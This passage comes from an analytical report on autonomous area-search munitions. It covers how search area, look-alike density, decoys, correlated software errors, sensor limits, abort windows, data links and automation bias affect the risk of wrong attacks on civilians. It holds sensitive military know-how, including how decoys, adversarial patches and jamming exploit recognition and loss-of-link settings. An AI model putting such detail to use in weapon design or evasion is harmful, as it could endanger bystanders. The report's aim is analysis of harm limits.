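Clustering can make the risk high in some searches even when the average is safe, as on the market days in the earlier example. It can also make the calculated average wrong. Two look-alikes per square kilometre could mean one lorry park with 40 vehicles in every 20 square kilometres. About one search circle in 40 would then contain a lorry park. The false attack probability would be 33 per cent in those circles and would average 0.8 per cent over all circles. But if launcher crews hide among other heavy vehicles, so that one search circle in four contains a lorry park, the average rises to 8 per cent.

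An enemy can also place look-alikes deliberately. Jacques calculates the overall rate of wrong attacks by multiplying density by false report rate for each kind of object and adding the results. On the farmland of the first case, ordinary vehicles contribute 0.02 per square kilometre. If the enemy adds one decoy per ten square kilometres, and the weapon reports a decoy as a target half the time, the decoys contribute another 0.05. The permitted area then falls from 0.50 to 0.14 square kilometres, although there is only one decoy for every 20 ordinary look-alikes. The enemy can also place decoys after the planner has counted the look-alikes. An attack on a decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a row of houses, it could also kill the people in them.

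### Launching many weapons

The formula applies to one weapon. If a commander sends 100, each to search its own half-square-kilometre circle with a 1 per cent ceiling on the chance of a wrong attack, the expected number of wrong attacks is one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. To keep the chance for the whole launch at 1 per cent, the 100 circles together could cover only 0.50 square kilometres. The limit applies to the total area searched, so using more weapons doesn't raise it.

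If ten weapons all search the same circle, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.1, ten times the figure for one weapon. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. If identical software makes every weapon repeat the same mistake, there is a 1 per cent chance of ten wrong attacks. Judged only by the chance of any wrong attack, the second case looks almost ten times safer, although the expected number is the same. A planner using several weapons should therefore limit both the chance of any wrong attack and the expected number.

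CNAS warns that a software flaw in one system will probably be present in every identical system, so weapons of the same type are likely to make the same mistakes. It cites eight crewed F-22 fighters that suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a problem that testing had not revealed. Suppose the false report rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent in some kind of weather. The 100 weapons in separate circles would then make about 18 wrong attacks. A commander who launched them one at a time and checked each result could stop after the first wrong attack. CNAS recommends assessing the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, and lists geographic reach among the factors that increase it.

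Shared errors also make it less useful to have a second weapon confirm the first one's declaration. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions that attacked only if both declared the same object a target. In a case with many wrong declarations, this raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 to 49 per cent. When wrong declarations were rare and the warhead was powerful, it slightly lowered the chance, because the pair also rejected more real targets. His formula for the pair assumes that their errors are independent, in which case a 1 per cent false report rate falls to one in 10,000 and the farmland search could cover 50 square kilometres. If the second weapon repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the area falls to one square kilometre.

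### Published models and rules

In 2005, Kish published essentially the same equation, but took the search area as given and solved for the recognition rate that just meets the ceiling. Kish's equation applies to a vehicle with unlimited warheads, which keeps searching after each attack. Kish says planners can use it for any number of warheads when the ceiling is below 20 per cent.

Solving for the recognition rate can hide the fact that a planned search is too large, which solving for the area would show. With the farmland density, a *c* of 100 and a 1 per cent ceiling, the required recognition rate is about 50 per cent for a search of half a square kilometre and 1 per cent for a search of 50 square kilometres. At the lower rate, the weapon would stay within the ceiling by failing to recognise 99 targets out of 100.

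Kish's example of a weapon that can change its coverage rate also has two look-alikes per square kilometre, with ceilings from 5 to 40 per cent. A ceiling of 20 per cent would increase the permitted area in the first farmland case from 0.50 to 11 square kilometres, so the choice of ceiling can matter as much as a tenfold improvement in the software.

Other models focus on the weapon's chance of success. Jacques found that for a search of 50 square kilometres, this chance begins to fall rapidly when the expected number of wrong attacks exceeds one per 100 square kilometres. At that rate, if the target has left the area, the weapon has a 39 per cent chance of attacking something else. Limiting that chance to 1 per cent would require a rate about 50 times lower. A designer who watched only the success rate would notice the problem only after the risk to people in objects resembling the target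 had become far too high. Kress, Baggesen and Gofer (2006), in *Probability Modeling of Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, model a pack of armed drones loitering over a target area. Their methods range from a simple formula to a large Markov chain, which tracks how a system moves at random from one state to the next.

The American military texts discussed earlier limit the inputs to this calculation separately. The U.S. Army's sample standards accept a 15-minute-old report of a Tor air defence system, and the collateral damage procedure limits casualties around an aimpoint. Neither uses these limits to calculate a search area. If the Tor had been driving at 40 kilometres an hour since the report, it could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. On the farmland of the first case, searching that whole area would be expected to produce about six wrong declarations.

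Diplomats have come closer to limiting the search itself. *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE LAWS), would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. The paragraph listing these limits gives no figures and no method for choosing them. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with agreed elements for a future instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states decided in November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not open treaty negotiations.

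If states ever add numerical limits, a single maximum search area would be a poor choice. With the same software and the same limit on the probability of a false attack, a weapon may search half a square kilometre on the farmland and about a thousand square kilometres at sea. A common limit on that probability would suit both places, but other states could not check compliance without knowing the weapon's false report rate and the density of look-alikes where it was used.

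## What better sensors and onboard processing change

In the earlier farmland example, a 1 per cent ceiling on wrong attacks limited the weapon's search to half a square kilometre. Better equipment can help, but each improvement changes a different part of the calculation. Better navigation brings the weapon closer to the reported position, and a wider sensor lets it scan ground faster. Better recognition means it mistakes look-alikes for targets less often, and tracking helps it hit the object it identified.

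### Arriving in the right place

Many guided weapons find their position by satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. A weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates its position from measured accelerations and turns. Small errors add up, so the calculated position drifts further from the true one during the flight. Terrain matching corrects the drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map or image. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* ("Without GPS and constant communication", 2026), a Ukrainian news report from UNN, describes AI as helping drones and missiles navigate and correct their routes under jamming.

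Suppose jamming leaves the weapon's estimate of its own position with a CEP of 300 metres, and the parked launcher's reported position has a CEP of 24 metres. The combined error is 301 metres. If terrain matching cuts the weapon's own error to 10 metres, the combined error falls to 26 metres, and the area to search shrinks by a factor of about 134.

The same improvement is almost useless once the launcher has moved. Terrain matching also works poorly over water, flat desert or fresh snow, where the ground has few features or no longer resembles the stored image.

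### Scanning more ground

A wider or longer-range sensor lets a weapon scan more area per hour. This helps at sea, where fuel limited the earlier search more than the risk of a wrong attack did, and against a moving vehicle, which can enlarge the search area faster than a weapon scans it. It makes little difference on the farmland, because scanning faster would not enlarge the permitted area.

A wider view also shows less detail. If a camera covers twice the width and twice the length of ground with the same number of pixels, each vehicle takes up a quarter as many. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured how much an object's small size affects detection. They ran eight families of detection software on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. They scored the results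 by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the software finds the right objects, avoids false detections and draws accurate boxes around what it finds.

The best model scored 29.3 overall. On a stricter standard for the boxes, the best score for large objects was 58.9, but no model reached 10 for small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels in area) filmed from the air. These were off-the-shelf models without military training, so purpose-built software should do better. Some of the low scores also came from boxes that left out only a tank's gun barrel.

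A faster weapon has less time to observe each object. If the sensor sees 300 metres of ground along the flight path, the weapon Schulz simulated, which flies at 142 metres a second, keeps an object in view for about two seconds. A munition flying at 30 metres a second would have ten seconds, but with the same swath width it would scan 65 square kilometres an hour instead of 308.

A small, cheap weapon can carry only a small lens, which gathers less light and resolves less detail at a distance. Radar and laser sensors need power to transmit, and every extra sensor leaves less weight for fuel or the warhead.

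Computing power is less of an obstacle. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) processed images from three cameras on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer that a drone can carry. Processing each set of images took 16 milliseconds, during which Schulz's weapon would fly 2.3 metres. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found similar hardware, a Jetson Orin module, and unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone.

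### Combining different sensors

Marzolf wrote that no single sensor can detect targets reliably in all environments, partly because enemies learn to hide from particular kinds. An infrared camera detects heat, such as an engine's, and works at night. Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio waves as it flies and combines the echoes into a picture, by day or night and in any weather. Laser ranging measures the distance to many points on an object to reveal its shape, but fog and smoke scatter the beam. A radio receiver can pick up an air defence radar from far away, but only while the radar is transmitting.

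*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides recognition from radar images into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large image that may contain a target, and classification then identifies each object. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a similar two-stage design for automatic target recognition in general. It calls look-alikes "clutter objects" and gives examples such as a hot patch of ground and an opening between two trees.

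A second type of sensor should lower the false report rate if it makes different mistakes from the first. It improves the whole operating curve, so the weapon can reject more look-alikes without missing more targets.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three cameras on a drone. One recorded infrared heat and another recorded 25 bands of mostly near-infrared light. The third measured polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which can make the edges of man-made objects stand out from vegetation. The software normally accepted a target only if detections from at least two cameras matched.

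With all three cameras, the detection system found 70 per cent of the camouflaged vehicles, compared with 62 per cent for the best single camera. About 10 per cent of its detections were wrong, more than the 8 per cent for the most precise single camera. The extra cameras therefore helped mainly by finding vehicles that one camera missed. For example, the infrared camera missed a metal tank because metal gives off little heat radiation.

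The share of wrong detections would be much higher in a search where targets are rare. The test data contained roughly one target per set of images, and the published rates imply about eight false detections per 100 sets. If a weapon examined 1,000 patches of ground and only one contained a launcher, it would make about 79 false detections at the test's rate and at most one correct detection. About 99 per cent of its detections would therefore be wrong.

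Requiring two sensors to agree works best for ruling out objects that resemble a target in only one way. A sunlit rock may be as warm as an engine but have the wrong shape. A fuel tanker has a warm engine and a metal body and is about as long as a launcher, so it could match a launcher on several sensors at once.

Published false alarm figures are also hard to use in the area formula. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes measuring false alarms by the share of an image's pixels that false detections cover and by the number of false detections per frame. A planner needs the number per square kilometre, and calculating it requires knowing how much ground each image shows and how much the images overlap.

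Detectors can differ greatly in how many false detections they produce. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) describes tests of software that looks for people. In scenes with no people, a detector called GLIP produced about 21 false detections per image at one threshold, while an adapted version of another, OWLv2, produced very few. If each image covered one hectare, GLIP's rate would be about 2,100 false detections per square kilometre, compared with the 0.02 assumed in the farmland example.

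### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Most modern recognition software learns from labelled examples, and it may learn to tell vehicle types apart by something other than the vehicle itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicle types from the 1990s. The software named the right type 99 per cent of the time. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground, the software was still right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because it had learned to associate the ground with the vehicle.

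Software trained on newer radar data still lost most of its accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger radar collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained software on two simple scenes, where it reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on images it had not seen. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, its accuracy was 22.8 per cent. Hiding everything except the vehicle raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8 per cent with the background visible.

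Camouflage causes a similar loss in ordinary photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained software on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. The table gives their results as average precision and Shaya's as the percentage of vehicles named correctly, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

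| Change from the training images | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes (radar) | Accuracy | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Viewing angle 15° different (radar) | Accuracy | 83–89 | 57.9 |
| Viewing angle 30° different (radar) | Accuracy | 83–89 | 39.3 |
| Viewing angle 45° different (radar) | Accuracy | 83–89 | 26.0 |
| Foliage on the vehicle (photographs) | Average precision | 86.6 | 54.1 |
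| Netting (photographs) | Average precision | 86.6 | 60.4 |
| Multispectral camouflage (photographs) | Average precision | 86.6 | 75.4 |

The camouflage results come from close-up, ground-level photographs in which the vehicles were mostly still easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. From the air, finding the vehicles could also be difficult.

Stein and colleagues then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, which raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. The best overall method improved recognition under foliage and netting but made it slightly worse under multispectral camouflage, which is designed to defeat several kinds of sensor, so training for one kind of camouflage may not help with another.

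A weapon that first sees a vehicle from the side and then dives steeply towards it may get its closest look from an angle at which its software performs worst. In Shaya's tests, software that had not been trained on images taken from 60 degrees above the horizontal was at best 42 per cent accurate at that angle.

Uneven training data can make this worse. In one test, Shaya left a few vehicle types out of the training images at the test angle but included the others. At a 45-degree gap, the software correctly named 9 per cent of images of the missing types, compared with 22 per cent when every type was missing at that angle. It misidentified most of the rest as types included in training at that angle. A weapon trained on many overhead images of launchers but few of timber lorries might likewise label the lorries as launchers.

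These results do not provide a false report rate for the area formula, because Shaya's software had to choose one of the known types for every image. The fall from 97 to 23 per cent shows that a rate measured on familiar ground may be badly wrong elsewhere, but it does not show how many lorries a weapon would attack.

Software that detects vehicles in infrared images also loses accuracy in new places. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained detectors on three collections of drone images and tested them on two others. Average precision was 50.8 on the collection that looked more like the training images and 25.6 on the other, which drones filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Artificial infrared images made from colour photographs in the two new collections raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. A military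 could do this only if it had suitable photographs of the area beforehand.

The scoring rules can also make a system look better than it is. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers may excuse software for missing targets that are mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. A recognition rate calculated that way leaves out the vehicles that crews have hidden best. The chapter also lists damage among the conditions that affect performance. Neither Shaya nor Stein and colleagues tested its effect separately, so their figures do not show whether software would mistake a burnt-out lorry for a launcher, or attack a launcher that another weapon had already destroyed.

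### Decoys and disguises

Combining several types of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive to build. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but lack the heat and radar echo of a real one. An enemy can imitate those signals too, if the decoy is worth the cost.

False detection figures for ordinary scenes do not measure this risk. Wang and colleagues used plastic tanks and plastic missile vehicles in their tests, but as targets the software was meant to find. Their scores therefore cannot show how often the cameras would reject a plastic decoy.

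Radio emissions can mislead as well. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 because Russian forces were listening. The listeners were people, but fake signals could also deceive a weapon that identifies targets by certain signals.

Disguise can also hide a real target. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports tests of a printed patch designed to fool camera software when placed on the hull of an uncrewed boat. When the patch's designer had full access to the software, one detector missed 6 of 33 boats it had previously found, and another missed 8 of 35. The patch never made the software label a boat as harmless. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, although the samples were too small for exact comparisons.

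Radar could still follow the boats that the camera missed, and disagreement between the two sensors would be a warning. A weapon could call off an attack whenever its sensors disagreed. This would prevent some wrong attacks, but an enemy could also easily protect real targets by making the sensors disagree.

### Tracking an identified object

Once the software has identified an object, a tracker follows it from one image to the next. The last sighting is then only a fraction of a second old, so the search area stays small even if the target keeps driving.

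The danger comes when the weapon loses sight of the target, because it may then pick up the wrong one, as in the earlier example of the timber lorry. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that automatic contrast adjustment in thermal cameras could suddenly stop the software from detecting the target. The targets in those tests were drones, but smoke or trees can also break the track of a ground vehicle. Recognising one particular vehicle, which *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls "fingerprinting", would prevent the weapon from picking up the wrong one.

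Tracking does not correct a wrong identification either. It gives the software more images to examine, but images of a tanker from the same side are not independent checks, because whatever made the tanker resemble a launcher in the first image is probably still visible in the others.

### A second look from another munition

Another munition can examine the object from a different position. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated this at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The thesis compared three cases: munitions that worked alone, munitions that shared their finds and could attack one another's targets, and munitions that also took a second look at those finds before attacking.

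In the first experiments, cooperation did not increase the number of targets destroyed, because too many munitions attacked the same few objects. Dunkel then changed how the munitions chose between attacking and searching, and set the revised system to maximise targets destroyed and minimise wrong attacks. The table shows the average results per simulation for warheads with a 50 per cent chance of destroying a target.

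| Expected wrong attacks per km² for one munition | Targets destroyed (alone / shared attacks / second look) | Wrong attacks (alone / shared attacks / second look) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 1.93 / 1.89 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 / 1.49 / 1.76 | 1.28 / 0.88 / 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 / 1.32 / 1.85 | 2.35 / 1.65 / 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 / 0 / 1.78 | 3.72 / 0 / 0.41 |

Dunkel concluded that munitions using second looks destroyed fewer targets than munitions working alone when the expected rate of wrong attacks was below 0.005 per square kilometre, and more when it was higher. With no wrong attacks to prevent, they destroyed about 9 per cent fewer targets, because they spent time re-examining objects instead of searching. At 0.02 per square kilometre, the rate in the farmland example, they destroyed 28 per cent more targets and made 89 per cent fewer wrong attacks.

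Sharing attacks without a second look gave the worst results, because one munition's mistake could draw in the others. At the highest rate, the best setting was not to attack anything.

The simulation favored cooperation by assuming that the targets stood still and every munition received every message. It also drew each classification at random, regardless of viewing angle. Real munitions with the same software are likely to repeat some of each other's mistakes, as in Jacques's example, so second looks would probably prevent fewer wrong attacks than the table shows.

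### Whether a last check makes autonomy safer

Supporters of onboard processing argue that a weapon can observe the target later and from closer range than any analyst could. It might detect a bus that had just arrived, for example, and turn away. Because it has no crew to protect, it could also wait for a better view or abort the attack.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building that a weapon is about to strike, and suggests that it would be just for the weapon to abort, reduce its effect or change course. In another hypothetical case, the weapon can compare faster than a person could the harm from striking two corners of a building, and it chooses the less harmful one. Devitt's argument depends on the weapon's reasoning being robust.

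The argument is strongest when a person has already chosen the target. The onboard check can then only cancel or adjust an attack that would otherwise go ahead, and its main drawback is missed targets. In an area search, the software also chooses what to attack, and a check for bystanders would not protect people inside a vehicle that the software had misidentified.

Critics can also point out that recognising a type of object is not enough to show that it may be attacked. The same lorry may carry ammunition one day and a family the next. A launcher looks the same after its crew get out to surrender. Liezenga and colleagues merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, and acknowledged that an operator would still have to judge the threat posed by anything their software found.

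Devitt retells a story by Paul Scharre about a girl in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team with her goats while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not target her. Devitt suggests that an autonomous weapon might have targeted her, perhaps lawfully. Better sensors would help a weapon detect the radio but would not give it the soldiers' reasons for holding fire.

Confidence scores can give false reassurance. Recognition software usually attaches a score to each declaration, and people may read 95 per cent as a 95 per cent chance that the object is a target. If that figure is correct in a test with equal numbers of targets and look-alikes, the chance is only 28 per cent for the same evidence in an area with 50 look-alikes for every target. The score can also be high for something unlike any training example, as with the patterns of static described earlier.

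Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera software alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. This is a serious problem for area search, because jamming is one of the main reasons to want a weapon that can search without an operator.

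Commanders may also use better recognition to search more ground instead of reducing risk. In the farmland example, a tenfold improvement in the software allowed a search ten times as large under the same ceiling, which left the chance of a wrong attack as high as before. To make the search safer, the commander would have to lower the ceiling or keep the original area.

### Estimating collateral damage on board

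A weapon's camera cannot count people indoors, so an onboard estimate of how many people are inside would still depend on population tables. Even people outdoors may be hard to detect in time. Suppose a camera spreads 1,000 pixels across a 30-degree view and the weapon dives at 100 metres a second. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, seen upright, counts as "small" by the standard in Liezenga and colleagues' tests until the weapon is about 55 metres away, roughly half a second before impact. A longer lens would show the person sooner but take in less of the surroundings.

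False detections can stop a weapon from attacking when no one is there. In the search-and-rescue tests, GLIP reported a person in every image at that threshold, so a weapon that called off its attack whenever GLIP reported someone would never have attacked in the empty scenes. A stricter threshold would allow more attacks, but the detector could then miss real people.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any weapon in service estimates collateral damage on board. Devitt's examples are hypothetical. The software Katola describes is evidence of object recognition, which a weapon needs to find a target, but not of casualty estimation. A video of a weapon turning away from a person would not show that it had estimated casualties, since a simple rule or a remote operator could produce the same behaviour. Convincing evidence would include records of the weapon's estimates before attacks or realistic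 trials, together with independent counts of the people present.

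## Human control during the search: data links, time to abort and workload

A person who checks each object before an attack can stop a weapon whose software has mistaken a fuel tanker for a missile launcher. The check helps only if the person has enough time and can see something the software missed.

### Three arrangements for the same search

Suppose a weapon is searching a wooded district and its software classifies a long vehicle under the trees as the launcher. What happens next depends on which of three arrangements the commander chose before launch.

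| | A person approves each attack | A person can stop an attack | People set limits before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the declaration | The weapon sends a picture and waits | The weapon sends a picture and starts its attack | The weapon starts its attack |
| If the person does nothing | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| Abort window | From the declaration, through the wait for approval, until a stop command would arrive too late | From the declaration until a stop command would arrive too late | None |
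| Usual result of too little time | A missed target | A wrong attack | A wrong attack |

The first two arrangements can use the same screen, link and operator, but if the operator is looking at something else, the weapon waits for approval in one and attacks in the other. An operator who believes that the weapon is waiting, when it is already diving, may not hurry to stop it. The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons addresses this by requiring a display that trained operators can easily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must take and which the system will take, according to the annotated edition from CNAS (2023).

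In the third arrangement, people have no control over the attack beyond the limits they set before launch.

### How long a person has

On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, two US F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a missile that an officer in the aircraft steers by remote control, using an infrared picture from the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording clearly showed an Orthodox church, and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

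CNAS uses the case to separate three jobs people do in an attack. The officer guided the missile, judged that the target did not justify hitting a church, and acted as a fail-safe when the situation differed from the plan. Software can guide the missile and leave the other two jobs to a person, but only if that person has time to do them.

The officer needed about nine seconds, and was already watching that one missile. For a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it, the time left for a decision is

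time to decide = (range ÷ closing speed) − time needed to turn away − 2 × link delay

The link delay counts twice, once for the picture to reach the person and once for the command to reach the weapon. The examples below assume a delay of one second each way and a weapon that can turn away until three seconds before impact.

| | Slow weapon, early declaration | Fast weapon, early declaration | Slow weapon, late declaration |
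|---|---|---|---|
| Range at declaration | 2,000 m | 2,000 m | 500 m |
| Closing speed | 50 m/s | 142 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Time to impact | 40 s | 14 s | 10 s |
| Abort window | 36 s | 10 s | 6 s |
| Time to decide | 35 s | 9 s | 5 s |
| Margin if the person needs 9 s | 26 s | 0 s | 4 s too short |
| Margin if the person needs 20 s | 15 s | 11 s too short | 15 s too short |

In the last column, the operator has a working link and a stop button but cannot use them in time, so the power to stop the attack is only formal. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a person paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act. That is the limit for a reflex; deciding whether a lorry is a launcher takes much longer.

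The first column may also overstate the time an operator has to decide. In Serbia the crew had a picture throughout the approach, but it became useful only near the end. If an operator can't tell a tanker from a launcher until the weapon is 500 metres away, an earlier declaration adds 30 seconds in which the picture is too blurred to identify the target, and the operator still has only the five seconds in the last column to decide.

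When a person has to approve the attack, the weapon can circle while it waits for an answer. If time runs out without one, it doesn't attack. The launcher may leave during the wait. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds, so the weapon has to keep tracking it.

### A small picture over a weak link

Live video needs a high-bandwidth link, which jamming or distance may rule out. Onboard software can send less data by picking out one object and transmitting a still picture of it. CNAS suggests that a drone could use a relatively low-bandwidth link to send an image of the proposed target and its surroundings, perhaps to a crewed aircraft nearby, since jam-resistant links have limited range.

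A weak data link makes a veto useless well before it makes approval impossible. Suppose the picture is 400 kilobits and video would need 2,000 kilobits a second. A link that carries 100 kilobits a second can't carry the video, but it delivers the picture in four seconds. A link a tenth as fast takes 40 seconds, which is as long as the slow weapon in the table takes to hit its target. A person who could only stop the attack would receive the picture at the moment of impact. If the weapon instead needed a person's approval to attack, it could circle for a minute and the same link would still be usable.

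The drawback of sending only a cropped image is that the software selects what the operator sees. A close crop of a vehicle may leave out the petrol station next to it, which would have shown that the vehicle was a tanker. Including the surroundings makes the image larger and slower to arrive, but without them the operator may be able to do little more than repeat the software's classification.

### When the link fails

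The same onboard processing can complete an attack after the data link is lost, so someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if that happens.

| Choice | What the weapon does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue an approved attack | Attacks the target a person has already approved | Nobody can react if a bus arrives or the tracker switches to another vehicle |
| Continue the search | Attacks whatever its software declares a target | It becomes fully autonomous |
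| Return | Flies to a recovery point | Many munitions can't land, and jamming defeats the mission |
| Loiter | Waits for the link to come back | Fuel runs out, and then it needs another instruction |
| Self-destruct | Destroys itself | The explosion or debris may hurt people below |

Some unarmed aircraft already have instructions for what to do if they lose their data link. The US Global Hawk surveillance drone lands itself at an emergency airfield, according to Technology and Society.

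CNAS sorts the rules for armed vehicles that have lost their data link into three groups. Under a "fail-safe" rule, the vehicle attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" rule also lets it use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" rule lets it attack targets that nobody has approved. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive prohibited fail-deadly rules for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, requiring designs that would not select and attack new targets after communications were degraded or lost.

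An enemy who knows how the weapon is set to respond to a lost data link can exploit that setting. If the weapon returns when it loses the link, the enemy can protect the launcher by jamming. If it continues the search, jamming removes the human check, possibly over a town. A planner who chooses to continue the search should therefore limit its area as if the weapon had no operator. On the farmland in the earlier calculation, that limit is half a square kilometre, however good the operator is.

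According to CNAS, malicious software can get in during maintenance even if a weapon has no data link, and nobody could then stop the weapon. CNAS therefore calls it a strange choice to leave out the link to prevent enemy hacking, as some people might prefer to do.

### How well people judge a machine's proposals

People can wrongly accept a machine's proposal (automation bias) or wrongly reject it (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured both errors in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

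Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives cadets an 8 per cent chance of switching to it and the public an 18 per cent chance.

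Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is a doubtful measure of distrust because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

The cadets' advantage may come from training, but the study can't prove this. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. They were also students working at a screen, with no weapon in flight.

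A harder task gave a much worse result. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, but when it disagreed they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

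Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not model real targeting. Their participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's assessment against, whereas the cadets could look at the aircraft again. An operator with a blurred crop of a vehicle is probably closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

Evidence from outside the military also suggests that automation bias depends on the conditions of use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make its effects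 worse.

Reliable software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of overreliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to mistake a tanker for a valid target.

The weapon may search a larger area if the operator catches more of its false declarations. On the farmland, the limit rises from 0.5 square kilometres without supervision to 5 if the operator approves one in ten false declarations. If the operator approves six in ten, close to the rate at which Holbrook's participants deferred, the limit rises only to 0.84 square kilometres.

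### Measuring the person's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object and *X* the person's decision to attack or not. The person's causal share is

share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

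*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the decision, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone knows the machine's answer. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the answer is known. The share is zero if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and one if the decision has no connection with the machine's answer.

Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets. A person who overrules it one time in ten, equally often in each direction, has a share of 47 per cent. The share falls to 8 per cent if the person overrules it one time in a hundred.

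Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. They measure the sensitivity of the person and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. In their example, if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent, because a rational operator would usually accept the machine's answer. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the person is almost fully responsible. Even with a much more sensitive machine, the person's share can rise to 40 or 50 per cent if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad a wrong attack would be.

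An operator can therefore have the final word on every attack and still change very few of them. But a high share shows only that the operator has influence, not that they have good judgement, because a person who overruled the machine at random one time in ten would also score 47 per cent. The model also ignores time, so it gives the same share to a person who approves attacks and one who can only stop them, although a weak data link or a short abort window affects the two very differently.

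### How many weapons one person can supervise

When several weapons need the same operator at once, some have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control has to include these waits, because they could cause the system to fail.

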